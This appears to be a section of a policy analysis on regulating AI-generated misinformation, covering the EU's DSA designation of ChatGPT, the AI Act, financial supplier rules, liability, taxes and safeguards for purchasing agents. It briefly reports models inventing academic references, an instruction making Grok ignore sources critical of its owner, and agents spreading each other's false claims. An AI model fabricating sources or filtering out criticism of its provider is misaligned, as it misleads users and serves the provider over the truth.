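On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to its announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot with this status, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI had reported an average of 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. The designation is not a finding of wrongdoing. By January 2027, OpenAI must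 assess and reduce systemic risks, including those to elections, public security, fundamental rights, minors and users' well-being. It must also pay for an independent audit every year, and violations can bring fines of up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. The Commission's DSA fines so far total €870 million, including €550 million for the online shop AliExpress in July.

The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers questions both with and without searching the web (Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*). It is unsettled how far the duties extend to answers that involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", in which case OpenAI would have to assess its risks too. Mondaq's *When A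 Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* expects other assistants with web search to follow, since the Commission considered what the service does rather than its maker's label for it.

The user threshold measures reach, which is only part of a participant's contribution to systemic risk. A service that supplies stock figures to forty hospital chains has forty customers, far below the threshold of 45 million users, however many purchases depend on it. Once a service is above the threshold, the DSA requires its provider to examine how the service's design creates risks. For OpenAI, this should include how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, as Vermeulen and Lemoine point out.

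Outside researchers can also request data to study systemic risks and judge whether the company's countermeasures are adequate. The data could provide some of the measurements that outsiders now lack, such as how many people received a particular false answer. Researchers could also use it to test Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's theory. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries reduce visits to news sites.

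The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant effect on the EU market, and can spread at scale to products built on those models. A model is presumed to have these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include the number of business and private users.

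Hacker and colleagues find that this definition fits false answers badly, because better models generally make fewer factual errors, and a risk that shrinks as models improve is hardly specific to the best ones. In one test they cite, GPT-3.5 invented 40% of its academic references and GPT-4 invented 29%. Hacker and colleagues see one narrow way the definition could still fit. An advanced model's rare errors may do more harm because they sound more convincing and come with plausible but misleading sources. Wider use of the advanced model could strengthen that argument, as in the earlier comparison of a popular model with a less accurate rival.

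A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how providers can comply. It lists four risks that every provider of such a model must assess: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Hallucinations appear only in an appendix, among the model tendencies that providers should consider when they look for further risks. A provider could therefore treat a deliberate influence campaign as a main risk but give little attention to an unintentional error about pumps.

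The two laws also overlap. If a model is part of a very large search engine, the AI Act presumes that the provider has met the corresponding duties by following the DSA, unless significant risks appear that the DSA does not cover. Hacker and colleagues accept this only if companies assess the model and the service together, because a search engine can spread a model's error to a mass audience. The Commission has been able to fine model providers under the AI Act only since 2 August 2026, so there is hardly any enforcement to judge yet. The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as in hiring, also require providers to manage the risk of false output. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed these rules to December 2027 and August 2028. Many ordinary chatbots would not fall under them.

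### Rules for suppliers that banks depend on

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, comes closer to testing how much a participant contributes to systemic risk. It lets the European supervisory authorities for finance designate technology suppliers as critical. They consider how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, how important the firms that rely on it are, whether those firms use it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. These criteria would capture a little-known service in a central position. In November 2025, the authorities designated 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but none of the companies known mainly for AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

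In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers.

Both regimes mainly address outages, cyberattacks and other disruptions. A model that answers every question promptly but gives a thousand traders the same false report might not count as a disruption. The rules also protect only finance, so they would not cover a service used by hospitals.

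| Regime | What brings a participant under it | What it covers of the participant's contribution to misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Reach, and then the company's own assessment of the harm its service causes |
| AI Act | Advanced capabilities, presumed from training compute | Little, since false answers fit the definition badly |
| EU rules for critical technology suppliers | Dependence of financial firms, and difficulty of replacement | Dependence, but not the accuracy of what the supplier delivers |
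| UK rules for critical third parties | Possible threat to financial stability or confidence | Dependence, but not the accuracy of what the supplier delivers |

A regulator could combine these approaches by using dependence to decide whom to supervise, and error rates and speed of correction to decide what to require of them. That would cover both the service with forty customers and a model that reaches most buyers through other companies' products. But nobody would know in advance whether the rules applied to them, whereas anyone can check whether they meet a threshold of 45 million users.

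### Liability for false answers

Liability makes a participant pay after the harm has happened. It works well when the loss follows directly from the answer. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had overpaid for a ticket because the airline's chatbot misinformed him about discounts for bereaved travellers. The case involved one chatbot, one customer and a known price difference, and the airline had to pay because it had put the chatbot on its website.

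A hospital that paid too much for pumps would have much more to prove. It would have to show that the model gave its purchasing agent a false answer, that the agent ordered because of that answer, and that the price would otherwise have been lower. Each of the other hospitals could have caused part of the increase, and the provider could blame the trade blog. In the example at the start of this section, the provider begins checking only if it expects to pay for at least 30% of the harm. If hospitals can prove their case less than 30% of the time, ordinary damages will not change its behaviour.

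New EU product liability rules will help some victims. They cover software, including AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and let courts presume a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But they compensate individuals for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not businesses for higher prices, and they do not treat mere information as a product. An injured patient would have a better claim than the hospital, but would still have to trace the injury back through a long chain of events to a defective system. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposed directive that would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases.

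Courts have dealt with untraceable causes before. In 1980, the Supreme Court of California considered the case of a woman harmed by a drug her mother had taken decades earlier. Many companies had sold the same drug, and she could not show who had made the pills. The court allowed her to recover damages from each company in proportion to its market share. This rule would suit a case in which four providers all gave the same false answer and no single provider's error was decisive. It would work less well if one provider corrected its answer within an hour and another left it for weeks, because their market shares would not reflect that difference.

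Strict liability could also make models less useful. A provider that pays for every error but earns nothing extra for a correct answer may stop answering questions about medical supplies. More refusals would be welcome to some extent, since the assistants in the EBU and BBC study refused almost no questions, but a hospital with a real shortage needs an answer.

### Taxes, penalties and reputation

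A government can tax a harmful activity without proving who harmed whom. A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, charges a polluter for the harm each additional unit of pollution does to others. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) include misinformation and hallucinations among the harms that might justify taxing AI. They write that such a tax can discourage a harmful activity, compensate those who suffer from it, and pay for oversight. Tax authorities already exist and know how to audit companies, so a tax could start sooner than a new system of supervision.

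It is hard to choose what to tax. Electricity use is easy to measure but has little to do with accuracy. With a tax of one cent per answer, the company behind the popular model with 500 million answers a day would owe $5 million daily, and it would owe just as much after halving the model's errors. Only a tax on false answers would reward the company for checking, but someone would have to count the false answers. Faivre and Cen also warn that companies may pass a tax on to customers, move to places with lower taxes or use their political influence to shape the tax. They see taxes as a complement to other rules.

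Even a crude tax could fund regular testing of models, or reporting on subjects that no advertiser supports. Funding such reporting would directly address Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's concern, because it would pay for true content without requiring anyone to identify every falsehood. Whoever distributed the money would still have to decide which reporters should receive it.

Penalties can also work together with reputation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance*, model a regulator, AI companies and users who gradually adopt whatever strategy pays best. In their equations, companies move towards true information when

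y(R + L) + zF(1 + α) > C

Here y is the share of users who rely on the model, R is the revenue from a true answer, and L is the loss of reputation from a false one. The share of regulators who enforce the rules is z, the reward for compliance is F, the fine is αF, and C is the cost of producing true information. Suppose C is 10, R + L is 12, and half of users rely on the model. The market then contributes 6, so the regulator has to contribute more than 4.

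Li and colleagues conclude that neither regulation nor the market can curb misinformation alone. Their equations support a weaker conclusion, since either fines or reputational losses could exceed the cost on their own if they were large enough. The model also omits what a company earns from a false answer that users believe. Such earnings are the main reason to fear competition for customers, and El and Zou's sales experiment shows how they might arise. Including them would raise the fines or reputational losses needed to keep companies honest.

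### Matching safeguards to the way an error spreads

Laws and taxes can give a participant a reason to act, but the right action depends on how the error spreads. The last row of the table covers retraining feedback, in which a model learns from content that its own earlier answers helped create.

| How the error spreads | Safeguards | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A model reads a planted or mistaken page | Filtering sources | Someone has to decide what to exclude |
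| Many buyers rely on the same or similar models | Using different models and different sources | Capable models make many of the same errors |
| Agents adopt each other's claims | Dividing agents into segments, checking claims independently | Segments that read the same page still fail together |
| A model learns from the effects of its own answers | Slower retraining, leaving such content out of the training data | Old errors stay longer, and such content is hard to recognise |

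Filtering is easiest when someone else has already decided what to exclude, as with outlets on a public sanctions list. In other cases, someone has to judge what is true, and no obvious candidate is always right. A filter that accepted all posts from official accounts would have let through the US energy secretary's false post about the tanker. Filtering also gives power to whoever controls the filter. The instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation was a filter, and it removed criticism of the provider's owner.

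A provider can reduce this problem by filtering for evidence instead of truth. Its model could report a shortage only if the page named a document or a person at the company, and otherwise label the claim unconfirmed. This would have stopped the blogger's claim if he gave no source, but not if he cited the notice he misread. It would also delay some true reports from people who cannot reveal their sources. Publishing the rules would at least let outsiders notice when a provider used the filter for its own benefit.

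Retraining a model less often gives people more time to correct an error before the model learns it. But this would do little in the pump example, because the model found the blog through a web search. It would also leave any false claim the model had already learned in place for longer. Excluding pages that merely repeat the model's own answers would be better in principle, but the outlets that reported longer delivery times were describing real delays, so this rule would not exclude their reports.

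Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same errors. Using different sources should help more, since a model that reads the maker's own stock figures can be right when every model that reads the blog is wrong. Using different models also does not stop agents from reacting more strongly to one another under stress. To address this, Nagaraj and Lee recommend varying the environments in which agents interact. For example, purchasing agents could see stock figures from different suppliers instead of one shared list of everyone's orders.

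### Whether anything except prevention works

Nagaraj and Lee hold that the most dangerous part of the risk can be reduced only in advance, for example by removing an agent's ability to take a catastrophic action or by limiting how many agents depend on the same model. Monitoring, detection and repair do not reduce it, in their view. By contrast, Zhang and Zhang propose a pollution index and want regulators to adjust taxes and other rules continually as it changes. In experiments with groups of agents, intervening during operation also helped, both when the owner adjusted how much the agents trusted each other and when a system checked their messages against confirmed claims.

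These positions differ mainly because of an assumption about irreversible harm. In Nagaraj and Lee's formula for expected harm, the fraction that remains is 1 − dr, where d is the chance of detection and r is the chance of repair. If r is 0.9, raising d from 0.6 to 0.95 reduces the remaining harm from 46% to about 15%. If the harm is irreversible, r is zero and all of the harm remains, however good the detection is.

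Nagaraj and Lee also assume that nobody can stop an irreversible action between the agent's decision and its effect, so their conclusion follows almost by definition. They agree that monitoring and repair "work, and work well" for other harms. The experiments with groups of agents do not contradict them, because a wrong answer in a test does no lasting damage and the next round can correct it.

Deliberate attacks strengthen the case for prevention. A model shared by many agents is an attractive target because an attacker who finds one weakness can use it against all of them. Better detection may also lead attackers to concentrate on harm that nobody can undo. Detection has to keep improving as attackers do. Limits on an agent's access do not, because an attacker cannot use an agent to empty a bank account it has no access to.

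Much of the harm from misinformation lies between these extremes and becomes harder to reverse with time. A provider can correct a false answer, and a supplier can cancel an order that has not left the warehouse. Once the pumps have gone to hospitals that do not need them, redistributing them takes weeks, and a patient who went without treatment may never recover. Detecting misinformation on the first day is therefore much more valuable than detecting it on the tenth.

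Some safeguards do not fit neatly into one category. For example, a hospital chain might bar its agent from ordering more than twice the usual number of pumps until a buyer has phoned the manufacturer. The limit is prevention, since the chain sets it before anything goes wrong. The phone call is a check during operation, and it works only because the limit holds the order until someone can make the call. The delay does little harm when there is no shortage. In a shortage, however, the chain joins the queue a day late, and if its competitors have no such rule, it may decide that waiting is too risky.
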